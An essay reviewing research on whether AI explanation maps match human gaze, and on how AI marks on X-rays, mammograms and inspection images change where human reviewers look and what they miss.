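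Agrawal and colleagues trained a search version of DeepGaze3.5-VL on it, changing only the prompt, which now named the object to find (a clock, for example). The model gained 3.27 bits per fixation over the centre bias on search, against 2.15 on free viewing. The gain on search was 4.23 bits when the object was in the picture, so the model typically gave the fixated place about 19 times the probability that the centre bias did. The gain fell to 2.29 bits when the object was missing. The advantage on search was present from the first eye movement, and the model did about as well on objects it had not been trained to find.

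A task can therefore make gaze easier to predict, provided the model is given the task and the picture contains something to find. But 3.27 and 2.15 are gains over different baselines, because each data set has its own centre map. Agrawal and colleagues conclude from the 2.29 score that people who can't find the object fall back on scanning that resembles free exploration. The score alone isn't enough to show that, because two patterns of gaze can be equally easy to predict even if they lie in different places.

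Free viewing and search have something in common. *Unified Attention Modeling for Efficient Free-Viewing and Visual Search via Shared Representations* (2025) reused layers from a network trained on free viewing in a search model. For most objects, the model's predicted paths were similar to those of a network trained wholly on search, and on newly collected pictures it did better in most cases. In *Modeling Human Visual Search in Natural Scenes*, Bujia, Sclar and colleagues (2022) used saliency more narrowly. A saliency map supplies their model's first guess about where the target might be, and a Bayesian searcher, which treats each fixation as a way of gathering evidence, then guides the search. Saliency is useful in both models, but neither relies on it alone.

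*Chartist* (2025) predicts how people's eyes move over a chart when they have a stated task, which earlier models for charts could not do. Reading a chart this way is somewhat closer to review than search is, since a chart reader also looks for evidence to settle a question. But unlike someone finding a clock or reading a chart, a reviewer starts with somebody else's answer rather than a question.

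### Accepting, rejecting and correcting

Participants in these experiments were not asked to accept, reject or correct an AI's output, so applying the results to review requires an inference. The most likely inference is that the three acts require different fixations, though the case is stronger for correcting than for accepting or rejecting.

A radiologist checking an AI mark doesn't know at the start whether they will accept or reject it, so the first few fixations should look the same either way. Later fixations may also look the same if all the evidence is in one place, as it was at the front of the vehicle for speed and arrival time. Otherwise, they should start to differ as the radiologist gathers evidence. If there is an obvious nodule under the mark, a short look may be enough to accept it. If there isn't, the radiologist has to find out what else could have produced the shadow,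 perhaps a rib crossing a blood vessel, and may have to look some way from the mark. In a loose parallel, people searching for an object get the same instruction whether or not it is there, but their gaze is much harder to predict when it is missing.

Correcting an AI output begins with a similar check, but the radiologist then has to find a new answer. To redraw an outline that is too small, they have to look along the edge of the nodule. To move a finding to the right place, they have to search the rest of the lung, and to change "nodule" to another diagnosis, they have to look for features that distinguish the two. A map that explains the AI's original answer won't necessarily mark any of these. It would have the same limitation as the saliency model did when the students switched to counting animals.

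An explanation map could thus predict gaze well when a reviewer quickly accepts an output and poorly when the reviewer rejects or corrects it. If a study pooled these cases into one agreement score, the score would fall in between and would depend on how often the AI was right.

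## Do explanation maps match the gaze of people who cannot see them?

Researchers have tested several times whether people and models use the same evidence by having people do a model's task without seeing its explanation map. In photographs with one obvious object, maps and gaze overlap well above chance. The overlap is much lower in photographs without such an object, and on chest X-rays nearly all of it comes from the habit of looking at lungs. The overlap also depends on what people are doing. Explanation maps tend to match the areas people focus on when deliberately explaining or outlining better than the areas they look at quickly to reach an answer.

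### Sorting photographs and outlining the evidence

In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023), 25 people sorted 60 photographs into six categories three times: lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. In the first round, they only pressed a key for the category while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In the second, they also had to look deliberately at the parts that mattered most for their choice, which the researchers call gaze-pointing. In the third, they chose a category and then outlined the relevant area with a mouse. The researchers used Grad-CAM to make explanation maps from ResNet-152, a network design from 2016. They always made the map for the correct category, even if the network had chosen another.

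Müller and colleagues combined the 25 people's data into one map for each task and photograph, and kept only the highest-valued 5% of each map's area. They calculated the Dice score, which for two areas of equal size is the share of one that lies inside the other. Two such areas placed at random would score about 0.05.

| Photographs | Ordinary gaze and Grad-CAM | Gaze-pointing and Grad-CAM | Outlines and Grad-CAM |
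|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses and windmills | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Offices and dining rooms | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Deserts and wheat fields | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Grad-CAM agreed best with the outlines when the image had a distinct object to draw around. Asking people to look at what mattered raised the agreement only for the rooms. In the landscapes, the outlines did about as badly as random placement, probably because no patch of sand is more typical of a desert than another. Some people outlined all the sand and others picked a small patch.

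Gaze did worse than outlines on the lighthouses partly because people also looked at other things that stood out, such as boats. Their gaze also drifted towards the middle of the landscapes even when nothing was there, which Grad-CAM's maps did not do. But Grad-CAM favoured the lower part of lighthouses and windmills, while people looked at and outlined the more distinctive upper part. It also missed a lighthouse in the snow and marked a car in an image of a lighthouse in a city.

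The three human maps overlapped with each other by 0.45 on average, and with Grad-CAM by 0.27. The same 25 people made all three human maps and saw every photograph three times, so the 0.45 doesn't measure agreement between different people and shouldn't be treated as the ceiling. Müller and colleagues did not report how a simple blob in the centre of the image would score. Some of the 0.40 for lighthouses and windmills may just reflect photographers putting the main object near the middle.

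The correlation scores show a somewhat different pattern from the Dice scores. Grad-CAM's correlation over the whole map was 0.54 with the outlines and 0.28 and 0.29 with the two kinds of gaze, and the type of photograph made no reliable difference. The correlation with outlines was 0.55 even in the landscapes, where the Dice score was 0.06, probably because outlines and Grad-CAM maps are both broad. The pooled outlines covered about 60% of a landscape, compared with about 23% for ordinary gaze. Two broad maps can rise and fall together over most of a picture while their peaks lie in different places. The peaks matter more for predicting where a reviewer will look first.

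### Naming an object and explaining the name

Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, tracked the gaze of 62 people as they named the objects in 160 photographs aloud, as quickly as they could. The same people then saw each photograph again with its correct label and typed an explanation of why the label fitted, written for an imagined reader who had never seen that kind of object, such as a very young child.

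The researchers compared both sets of gaze maps with explanation maps of ResNet-50, a smaller relative of the network in Müller's study. They made the explanation maps with Grad-CAM and two versions of RISE, a method related to occlusion. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and adds up the masks, weighting each mask by the model's score for the masked image. The second version corrects for the fact that random masks leave some pixels visible more often than others.

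Maps from all three methods matched gaze better when people were explaining than when they were naming. The match was best for people who explored a wide area as they explained, and worse for those who concentrated on the object. Corrected RISE matched gaze most closely in every comparison, followed by ordinary RISE and then Grad-CAM.

Qi, Zheng and colleagues suggest that someone naming a zebra needs only enough evidence to be sure, while someone explaining tries to cover everything relevant. An explanation map also marks everything that contributed to the model's score. This is plausible, but the difference may also come from viewing time. People named the objects in about one second, which leaves time for only three or four fixations. Typing an explanation takes longer, and more fixations make a fuller and smoother heatmap, which would look more like an explanation map whatever the person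 was thinking. One of the two similarity scores, cosine similarity, resembles correlation but doesn't first subtract each map's average, so it favours broad maps. Matching the number of fixations between the tasks would show how much of the difference has another cause.

The study has a good baseline, which uses hand-made outlines of the objects rather than a centre blob. The researchers compared these outlines with the gaze of the people who explored widely while explaining. The outlines matched gaze better than Grad-CAM did, about as well as ordinary RISE, and less well than corrected RISE. Someone who knew only where the zebra was could therefore have predicted gaze better than Grad-CAM did. Corrected RISE's better match is more interesting because it suggests some agreement about which parts of the zebra matter. Without a score for how well one person's gaze predicts another's, it's hard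 to tell how much better a map could have done.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), from the same group, had earlier argued in *HSI* that researchers should use the gaze of people who explain well as the standard for explanation maps, because the maps are meant to explain. In their pilot study, 20 people first viewed photographs freely and later explained the labels, and their gaze was more concentrated when they explained. Together with the later comparison, this suggests that people look most widely with no task, less widely when explaining and least widely when naming.

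Two computer vision experts gave higher ratings to the explanations of people who explored widely, so Yang and colleagues built their benchmark from those people's fixations. But the experts were rating how well an explanation would teach a beginner. Qi, Zheng and colleagues also asked other people to guess the label from the explanation alone, without the photograph. They guessed correctly 63% of the time with explanations from people who had concentrated on the object, and 53% of the time with the others. The best gaze to use as a benchmark therefore depends on what the explanation is for.

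A reviewer deciding whether to accept a label needs enough evidence to be sure, but doesn't have to teach anyone. This makes the reviewer more like the person naming the zebra, whose gaze the explanation maps matched less well.

### Finding vehicles

Object detection may be the task where models and people use the most similar evidence. A detector draws a box around each object it finds, and a person asked to find all the vehicles in a street scene has to look for the same objects. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) compared explanation maps for detectors with the gaze of people doing this task, and evaluated the maps by two standards.

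Plausibility is how well a map agrees with what people consider or treat as relevant, and human gaze is a common benchmark for it. Faithfulness is how accurately a map reflects what the model used, and it has to be tested on the model, usually by deletion. A researcher replaces the 1% of the image that the map scores highest with random noise, runs the model again and records its confidence, then repeats this with the next 1% until the whole image is noise. If the map is faithful, confidence drops sharply early on, so the area under the confidence curve is small.

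The deletion test works for any ranking of places in an image, so researchers can also run it on a gaze map. They delete the places people looked at most and see how soon the detector stops detecting the vehicle. By this test, the gaze maps were more faithful than the gradient-based explanation maps, meaning they better identified the parts of the image the detectors used.

The paper concludes that people and detectors attend to vehicles in similar ways and that the gradient methods are inadequate. Both conclusions seem reasonable, though the shape of the gaze maps may have contributed to the results. A gaze map consists of smooth blobs that cover whole vehicles, and deleting a whole vehicle would stop any detector from finding it. It would be useful to know how well a plain blob on every vehicle would have performed.

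The paper's remedy is HAG-XAI (Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI). It learns from recorded gaze how to scale and combine a network's feature maps and gradients, whereas Grad-CAM combines the feature maps by a fixed formula. According to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, the training maximises the similarity between the resulting map and human attention, measured by correlation and pixel-by-pixel error. The maps became more plausible for both detectors and image classifiers, but their faithfulness rose for detectors and fell for classifiers.

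*Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether maps help people understand a detector. The 68 participants predicted which vehicles Yolo-v5s, a vehicle detector from 2020, would find in unusual driving scenes and which other objects it would mistake for vehicles. They also judged whether covering part of a vehicle would change the detector's output. Between two rounds of predictions, everyone studied examples of the detector's hits, misses and false alarms, and one group could also switch on an explanation map for each example.

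Both groups got better at predicting false alarms and the effect of covering part of a vehicle, but the maps made no measurable difference to either improvement. Neither group got better at predicting which vehicles the detector would miss. After applying the deletion test to the participants' gaze, Qi, Liu and colleagues concluded that people already looked at the features that mattered to the detector, so the maps had little to add.

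That fits the 2023 result, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations. The maps came from a gradient method, though an improved one, and may not have been good enough. Explanation maps for detectors also typically mark nothing where the detector missed an object, so they could hardly have helped people predict misses. If the first explanation is right, though, a map tells people less the more closely it matches where they look unaided, which is awkward for anyone hoping to improve review this way.

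### Reading chest X-rays

Radiologists provide the hardest test, because much of their gaze follows the same routine for every film. In a 2021 study, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network, one plain and one with attention gates, to recognise 14 labels on chest X-rays. Attention gates are learned masks that strengthen some parts of a network's feature maps and weaken others. The researchers compared Grad-CAM maps from both networks, and the masks themselves, with the gaze of five radiologists who were dictating reports.

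| What stands in for one radiologist's gaze | Correlation | AUC | Centre-corrected correlation | Centre-corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze of the other radiologists | 0.632 | 0.790 | 0.028 | 0.558 |
| Outline of the lung region | 0.637 | 0.735 | −0.187 | about 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM, plain network, all labels | 0.437 | 0.696 | −0.067 | 0.522 |
| Grad-CAM, gated network, all labels | 0.343 | 0.678 | 0.029 | 0.529 |
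| Grad-CAM, gated network, predicted labels only | 0.194 | 0.583 | −0.002 | 0.512 |
| The better of two attention masks | 0.359 | 0.684 | −0.007 | 0.522 |

Before the correction, the lung outline beats every explanation map on both scores. After it, one Grad-CAM map has the same correlation as the other radiologists' gaze. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude from this that explanation maps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as other radiologists' gaze is. But both correlations are about 0.03, barely above zero, and the map was the best of eight they tried. On centre-corrected AUC, the same map's score is only half as far above chance as the radiologists' score.

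The row for predicted labels is closest to what a reviewer would see, because an AI system that reports a nodule would show the map for that nodule, not an average over 14 labels that include fractures and fluid. Limiting the maps to predicted labels removed most of the little remaining agreement.

Agreement was also higher on abnormal films. On the 74 abnormal films, the best map had a centre-corrected AUC of 0.538, compared with 0.566 for the other radiologists. On the 17 normal films, the map scored 0.497, which is chance, while the radiologists scored 0.532. Seventeen films is a small sample, but the result is plausible because a normal film has no abnormality to draw the model and the radiologist to the same place. It is also discouraging for review, because normal films are where a reviewer most needs to reject the output, since any abnormality an AI reports on them is a false alarm.

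Both networks were mediocre for their time, with an average AUC of about 0.77 for recognising the labels, so a better model might rely on more of the same evidence as radiologists. But later work gave the maps little support. In 2022 a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar compared seven explanation methods with radiologists at locating ten common abnormalities on chest X-rays, and all seven did worse, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. The comparison tested marking the abnormality rather than looking at it, so it is closer to the outlining task in Müller's experiment. Even the kind of human map that Grad-CAM matched best on photographs was therefore hard to match on X-rays.

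### Building the match in

Some researchers have responded to low agreement by using gaze to choose or make the maps. Yang and colleagues propose ranking explanation methods by how closely their maps resemble human gaze. HAG-XAI uses gaze to train the map without changing the model. Other researchers, commonly in recent medical work, train the model on gaze in the hope that it will learn to use the same evidence as experts.

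One argument for this work is that reviewers can only use a mark that makes sense to them. Müller and colleagues cite evidence that people lose trust in a classifier when it uses parts of an image that seem meaningless to them, even if it performs just as well. Another argument is that gaze contains expert knowledge that is expensive to collect in other ways. Recording a radiologist's gaze during routine reading shows where they looked without requiring them to draw outlines.

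Gaze data may also improve the model. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 studies in *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis* and argue that gaze can direct a model towards clinically relevant regions and away from accidental patterns in its training data. In one study, using predicted gaze to prepare the training images raised accuracy in classifying knee osteoarthritis from 55.3% to 58.8%. In another, a detector for a vaginal yeast infection produced fewer false positives when given experts' gaze as an input. These are modest gains on narrow tasks, and findings in radiology conflict on whether gaze training helps at all.

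The HAG-XAI result for detectors also suggests that, if gaze is more faithful to a model than the usual explanation maps are, adjusting a map towards gaze may correct the explanation method's mistakes.

*Seeing Through Experts Eyes* presents GazeX, one of the most ambitious models trained on gaze. GazeX is a two-billion-parameter vision-language model that writes chest X-ray reports and links each finding to places on the image. Its training data come from the same collection of recordings that Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used. For each finding, the developers took the fixations from the 2.5 seconds before the radiologist mentioned it and grouped them into clusters. The model learned to predict the clusters for a finding, to follow the order in which the radiologist looked at them, and to restore that order after the developers shuffled it.

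The similarity between GazeX's attention maps and those of individual radiologists averaged 0.872, compared with just over 0.90 between radiologists. Both figures are cosine similarities between maps that the developers built from smooth blobs, one for each cluster, to reduce noise in the raw gaze. Most of the blobs presumably lie over the lungs and heart on every film, so a typical gaze map that ignores the patient might also score well, as the lung outline did in the 2021 study. This comparison alone therefore can't show how much GazeX has learned about the individual film.

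A comparison with Qwen2-VL, the general model underlying GazeX, is more informative. GazeX's developers trained Qwen2-VL to draw boxes around the gaze clusters for each finding. The positions of its clusters correlated with the radiologists' at 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically, compared with 0.63 in both directions for GazeX. Both models received the same findings, so GazeX's extra training seems to have taught it more about where radiologists look for a particular finding.

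GazeX missed 27% of the findings that a majority of the radiologists reported, while individual radiologists missed 20% on average. The radiologists had an advantage in this comparison because each had a vote in the majority. GazeX's developers have not yet tested whether the marks reduce misses or false positives when radiologists use the system.

*Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) describes a similar model, CoGaze, whose predicted heatmaps line up with radiologists' gaze in the examples shown. The paper also includes Grad-CAM maps from a version trained to recognise a collapsed lung. These highlight the edges and tops of the lungs, where air tends to collect, and the paper takes this as a sign that the model's attention agrees with expert reasoning. The maps are plausible, but that doesn't show that they are faithful, meaning that the diagnosis depends on the highlighted areas.

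### A label in the corner

The main objection to gaze-like maps is that they can hide a model's reliance on the wrong evidence. Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, and the scanner prints a small label in the corner of every film. A model trained on the hospital's films could learn to associate the label with disease. It might then report a nodule whenever the label appears, and often be right for a reason unrelated to the lungs.

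In this invented case, the model's confidence is 0.9 when the label is visible and 0.1 when it is covered, whatever the rest of the film shows. We divide the film into four equal quarters. A radiologist spends 50% of the viewing time on a faint shadow in one lung, 30% on the rest of the lungs, 15% on the heart and surroundings, and 5% on the corner with the label. One explanation map puts all its weight on the label, and another exactly matches the radiologist's gaze. We test both by deletion, covering one quarter at a time from the highest weight to the lowest and joining the confidence scores with straight lines.

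| Explanation map | Correlation with gaze | Confidence after covering 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 parts | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the label | −0.68 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Copies the gaze | 1.00 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 |

The map that marks the label looks absurd, but it is faithful, and it gives the radiologist a good reason to distrust the finding. The map that copies the gaze is perfectly plausible, but the model used nothing that the map marks until the very last part. A radiologist who sees this map would look at the shadow, as they would have done anyway, and might believe that the model had independently noticed it.

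Real models take shortcuts of this kind. Müller and colleagues describe a study of skin disease classifiers whose explanation maps highlighted lips, hair or fingernails instead of the diseased skin. Agreement with people was low on those images, which exposed the problem. If the researchers had selected or trained the maps to agree with people, they might never have noticed it.

HAG-XAI's maps for detectors became more faithful as well as more plausible, which suggests that matching gaze need not make a map less faithful. That inference is reasonable for vehicles, where people and detectors already seem to rely on much the same evidence. For image classifiers, however, the average deletion score got worse. Even when the average improves, the maps can get worse on the few images where the model relied on something strange, and those are the images for which a reviewer most needs a faithful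 map.

The objection is weaker against training the model on gaze, because that training might stop the model from using the label. But a model can also learn to mark the places where radiologists look and still base its diagnosis on the label in the corner of the film, since accurate marks and an accurate diagnosis can reduce its training error independently. GazeX's diagnoses became less accurate when its developers removed parts of the gaze training, so the training affects more than the marks. To find out whether a particular nodule report depends on the place marked for it, the developers would have to cover that place and see whether the report changes, then restore it and do the same with the label.

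## Where do reviewers look when the AI's marks are on the screen?

Unlike a hidden map, a map on the screen can change the gaze it is supposed to predict. Marks on an image can change how soon the reviewer looks at the marked place, how long they look there, how much of the rest of the image they search, and whether they miss an unmarked target. These effects can occur separately. For example, a radiologist can look straight at a marked nodule and still search both lungs completely afterwards.

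Nearly all of the evidence comes from boxes and symbols that show where an AI has found something. Matsumoto and colleagues put boxes on chest X-rays. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial system that puts circles and diamonds on mammograms. *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* (Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues, 2024) gave dentists an AI overlay for finding tooth decay, which they could switch on and off. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) used hand-placed red boxes as stand-ins for explanation maps. *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?* (Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues, 2025) showed true explanation maps on the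 screen, but it had only ten participants.

A box and a faithful explanation map would differ most when the AI relies on the wrong evidence. In the invented example where the AI relies on a label in the corner of the film, a faithful map would mark the label, while a box would surround the supposed nodule, which a radiologist has an obvious reason to check.

### Reaching the marked place and staying there

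In the mammography study, 12 breast screening radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, both with and without AI support. The system gave each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100. With AI support, the radiologists' AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. AUC here measures diagnostic accuracy, not how well a map matches gaze, and is the chance that a radiologist rates an examination with cancer as more suspicious than one without. Sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, and specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 89.0% to 91.1%, but either of these two increases could be due to chance.

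The gaze results differ from those on chest X-rays in almost every respect except dwell time:

| With marks compared with no marks | Mammograms, Gommers and colleagues | Chest X-rays, Matsumoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s to 3.8 s (could be chance) | 1.3 s shorter |
| Dwell time on the lesion | 4.4 s to 5.4 s | 1.3 s longer |
| Reading time | 29.4 s to 30.8 s (could be chance) | 4.9 s longer |
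| Coverage | 11.1% to 9.5% | 10.5 points higher |

The most likely reason the mammography marks didn't speed up the first fixation is that they weren't on the screen yet. Gommers and colleagues compared coverage before and after the radiologists activated the marks, so the radiologists did at least some of their searching without them. The chest X-ray boxes, by contrast, were on the screen from the start. In the dental study, where using the AI was optional, dentists first switched it on after an average of 44% of their inspection time and kept it on for about a quarter of the time. A mark that appears after a reviewer has found the lesion can't help them find it, but it can prompt them to look again.

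Practice probably doesn't explain why the radiologists looked at the nodules sooner when the chest X-rays had boxes. All three read the films with boxes first, so practice should have made them faster in the later session, without boxes. Instead, each took longer to reach the nodule, with median times of 1.9, 2.7 and 1.4 seconds, compared with 1.0, 1.8 and 0.7 with boxes. The session order could more easily explain the longer dwell times with boxes, because people may study a film more carefully the first time they see it.

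The longer dwell times could come from capture, where the box itself holds attention, or from checking what is inside it. A comparison with the experiments by Müller and colleagues slightly favours checking. Their participants looked for small defects in chocolate bars, and a box around a defect didn't make them look at it for longer. A defect in plain chocolate is easy to recognise once found, whereas a white spot on a lung could be a nodule, a nipple or two overlapping ribs. If boxes held attention regardless of their contents, they should have done so on the chocolate too. But the chocolate inspectors had only five seconds per image and could finish as soon as they saw a defect, so they had little reason to keep looking.

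### Why coverage rose on X-rays and fell on mammograms

If reading time stays the same, extra time on a marked lesion leaves less for everything else. That would explain the narrower search on the mammograms, where reading time hardly changed. On the chest X-rays, reading took 4.9 seconds longer and only 1.3 seconds of that went to the nodule, leaving 3.6 seconds for the rest of the film or for things off it, such as the controls. Longer reading therefore explains much of the wider coverage, though the order of the sessions may have caused the longer reading.

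The two studies also defined coverage differently. Gommers and colleagues counted the parts of the breast within 2.5 degrees of a fixation. Matsumoto and colleagues counted every square of lung that the gaze path crossed, including during saccades. If a radiologist checks a boxed spot by looking back and forth between it and the same place on the other lung, each saccade may cross new squares and increase coverage by the X-ray study's definition. Coverage by fixations increases only if the eye stops somewhere new. High coverage in the X-ray study can therefore result from checking one mark thoroughly as well as from searching the whole film.

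Tracking problems are a less convincing explanation. Matsumoto and colleagues discarded 22 of the 96 films for one radiologist and 16 for another in the session without boxes because the eye tracker had lost too much data. Gaps in the remaining recordings could have made coverage in that session look too low. But the third radiologist's recordings were almost complete in both sessions, and that radiologist's median coverage per film still rose from 62.4% without boxes to 73.9% with them.

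The choice of images may also matter. The X-ray figures come only from films with a nodule and a correct box around it. The mammography coverage figures include women without cancer, and a low AI score may have led radiologists to finish those examinations sooner. Gommers suggests this in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), saying that low scores probably reassured radiologists, while high scores prompted a second, more careful look. If so, part of the fall in coverage came from the overall score and would have occurred even without circles or diamonds.

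The radiologists reading X-rays knew that the boxes had a sensitivity of 80%. They could expect one nodule in five to have no box, which gave them a reason to keep searching. Reviewers with a more accurate AI might sensibly search less.

The drop in coverage is the more trustworthy of the two results because it comes from 12 radiologists and is based on where their eyes stopped. But the drop is small, and a narrower search isn't necessarily worse. Gommers and colleagues call it more efficient because accuracy went up. That is reasonable for the cases they tested, but a radiologist who skips tissue the AI hasn't marked could miss a cancer there.

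The dentists' extra looking went mostly to the parts of the screen around the X-ray. With the AI available, their median time there rose from 2.3 to 5.5 seconds, while their time on the X-ray itself didn't change reliably. Their eyes moved from the AI's list of findings to the X-ray 912 times in total, compared with 131 times from the same area when there was no AI. The median inspection time rose from 87 to 109 seconds, though that difference could be chance. Castner and colleagues think the AI could interrupt an already efficient search, and they may be right, but a dentist would also have to look back and forth between the list and the X-ray to check the AI's findings. Measures of coverage on the X-ray would miss this change in where the dentists looked.

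### Targets without a mark

The main safety question is whether a mark in one place makes people miss something elsewhere. Researchers have studied this for decades with marks on mammograms, luggage scans and pictures of military terrain. As Müller and colleagues recount, people find marked targets more accurately but miss more unmarked ones. In a mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, marks on healthy tissue led readers to clear women who had cancer elsewhere in the image. Many writers describe such misses as a failure of attention without having the eye-tracking data they would need to tell whether people failed to look at the target or looked at it and misjudged it.

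Müller and colleagues tested this in their chocolate factory experiments. In each experiment, 30 people inspected a mould of 81 bars, one of which might have a small defect. They first saw a message stating whether the AI had classified the mould as faulty. In half of the trials, a red box then marked the supposed fault whenever the message was "faulty". In 10% of cases, the message was right but the box was around an intact bar some distance from the real fault. The researchers compared each kind of case with matching trials that had the same message but no boxes.

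The second experiment used only fractures, the hardest defect to see:

| AI's message and box | Looked at the fault: boxes off | Looked at the fault: boxes on | Wrong decisions: boxes off | Wrong decisions: boxes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty", with the box on the fault | 73.5% | 93.9% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| "Faulty", with the box on an intact bar | 74.9% | 53.6% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| "Okay" despite a fault, so no box | 68.9% | 68.4% | 43.1% | 50.9% |

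A correct box almost eliminated errors. A misplaced box reduced the time people spent searching the rest of the mould from 2.6 to 1.6 seconds, and they missed the fault much more often. Their decisions took about the same time either way because they spent the saved time inspecting the empty box, so measuring only decision times would have shown no effect.

With misplaced boxes, the share of trials in which people looked at the fault fell by 21 percentage points, and the error rate rose by 25 points, so most of the extra errors probably happened because people never looked at the fault. The effects were smaller in the first experiment, which was easier. There, the share of trials in which people looked at the fault fell from 85.8% to 75.5%, and the error rate rose from 17.2% to 27.4%.

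Few people stopped searching altogether. Most looked at the box, found nothing wrong, searched a bit more and then decided that the AI was mistaken about the mould. They treated a check of the boxed location as a check of the AI's claim that there was mould. Müller and colleagues point out that nobody would reason this way about a photograph of a dog. If an explanation map marked the grass beside the dog, people would conclude that something was wrong with the map or the model and still see that it was a dog. But anyone can recognise a dog at a glance, while checking 81 chocolate bars takes effort. Trusting a bad map is therefore likely to do the most harm when a full check takes the most work, as it does in reading a mammogram.

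As the bottom row of the table shows, people made about as many errors when the AI wrongly said "okay" as they did with a misplaced box. The misplaced box led to so many errors partly because it cancelled the benefit of a correct message. With no boxes, people still missed more faults when the message said "okay" (43.1%) than when it said "faulty" (29.3%). AI advice can therefore cause some errors even without a conspicuous mark drawing people's attention.

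Something similar may have happened to one of the three radiologists in the X-ray study, who followed the boxes more often than the other two. Twelve films had a nodule but no box. This radiologist found two of these nodules in the session with boxes and eight in the session without. The other two did slightly better in the session with boxes, where one found eight nodules instead of seven and the other found seven instead of five. Twelve more films had no box on the nodule and a wrong box elsewhere. On these, the first radiologist's accuracy fell from 62.5% without boxes to 16.7% with them, while the others' accuracy did not change.

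Results from one radiologist on 24 films can't establish much, but they show how averages can mislead. This radiologist's median coverage *rose* with boxes, from 46.8% to 52.9%, on the films where the box was right. Matsumoto and colleagues did not analyse gaze on the films where the box was missing or wrong, so coverage is unknown for the only films on which the boxes might have misled this radiologist.

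Specificity also fell for two of the three radiologists when the boxes were on, from 95.0% to 76.7% and from 96.7% to 86.7%. It rose from 63.3% to 81.7% for the third, who followed the boxes most. Of the 17 false alarms that the first two added between them, 14 were on normal films that had no box, so wrong boxes attracting the eye can't explain those 14. The radiologists may have been more willing to report a nodule in their first session, or may have worried about what the AI had missed.

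These experiments may underestimate how much people rely on marks in practice. Half of the mammograms and two thirds of the X-rays and chocolate moulds contained a target. In screening, cancers typically appear in fewer than 1% of cases, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, and people miss targets more often when they are rare. A reader who almost never finds a cancer outside the marks has little encouragement to keep looking there. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, note that millions of women a year have mammograms read with computer marks, yet several large studies found no benefit for detecting cancer. Part of the reason could be that the marks lead readers to miss more unmarked cancers, offsetting the gain from marked ones.

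In earlier experiments, people missed more cancers and raised more false alarms when a system with conspicuous marks failed. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) considered whether the marks were to blame, and studied systems that give only a yes-or-no recommendation. The chocolate results suggest that removing the marks would solve only part of the problem, because a wrong "okay" was harmful even without them.

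### Explanation maps in a textile factory

In an experiment by Azadi and colleagues on textile fibre production, ten people each made 20 decisions about how to act on a model's output. The task was based on predicting when maintenance is needed. Some people had explanation maps for the individual outputs and the rest did not. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

The people with maps looked less at the input data than those without, trusted the model more, and were less suspicious of it. This is worrying if maps are meant to encourage checking, because people need to look at the input data to find out whether the model is wrong. However, the map group's decisions were slightly closer to those of experts, and having a map didn't slow people down significantly.

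With ten people in two groups, one unusually trusting person could account for a good part of the difference. Looking less at the input is also hard to interpret. A map laid over the input repeats some of its data, so someone who studies the map may need less time with the original. More worryingly, they may look only at the highlighted parts and never see the rest. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to measure gaze on the unmarked data wherever it appears on the screen, including inside the map.

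In a later experiment, reported in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller asked people to keep or discard faulty chocolate bars and rate how bad the fault was, with heatmaps over the images in half of the trials. With heatmaps, people discarded more bars that had large but inconspicuous faults and fewer that had small but conspicuous ones. These shifts occurred only when people relied on the heatmap version without inspecting the original image. People who inspected the original may have been more careful to begin with, so the result doesn't prove that inspecting it would protect everyone, but it does give designers a reason to keep the original image easily available.

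### Hard edges and soft edges

Most explanation maps fade gradually, whereas boxes have hard edges, so the maps could in principle be less likely to draw people's attention away from unmarked targets.

Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, tested graded marks for tasks such as reading satellite and medical images. Their method, soft highlighting, makes each region of the image more or less conspicuous according to a classifier's confidence that it contains a target. In experiments with artificial and natural images, people did better with soft highlighting than with boxes. Kneusel and Mozer also remark that human experts typically reject boxes.

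An example suggests why grading the highlights might help. Suppose a classifier gives one shadow on an X-ray a 55% chance of being a nodule and another a 45% chance, and the system draws a box around anything above 50%. The radiologist sees one marked shadow and one unmarked shadow, though their probabilities are close. With soft highlighting, both shadows stand out a little, so neither looks like the answer.

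Older work on the shape of marks fits this. Krupinski and colleagues marked possible tumours on medical images with full circles, dashed circles or a pair of vertical bars. Müller and colleagues report that the full circles helped people most when the tumour was inside the mark and hurt them most when it was outside. A stronger mark seems to increase both the benefit and the harm.

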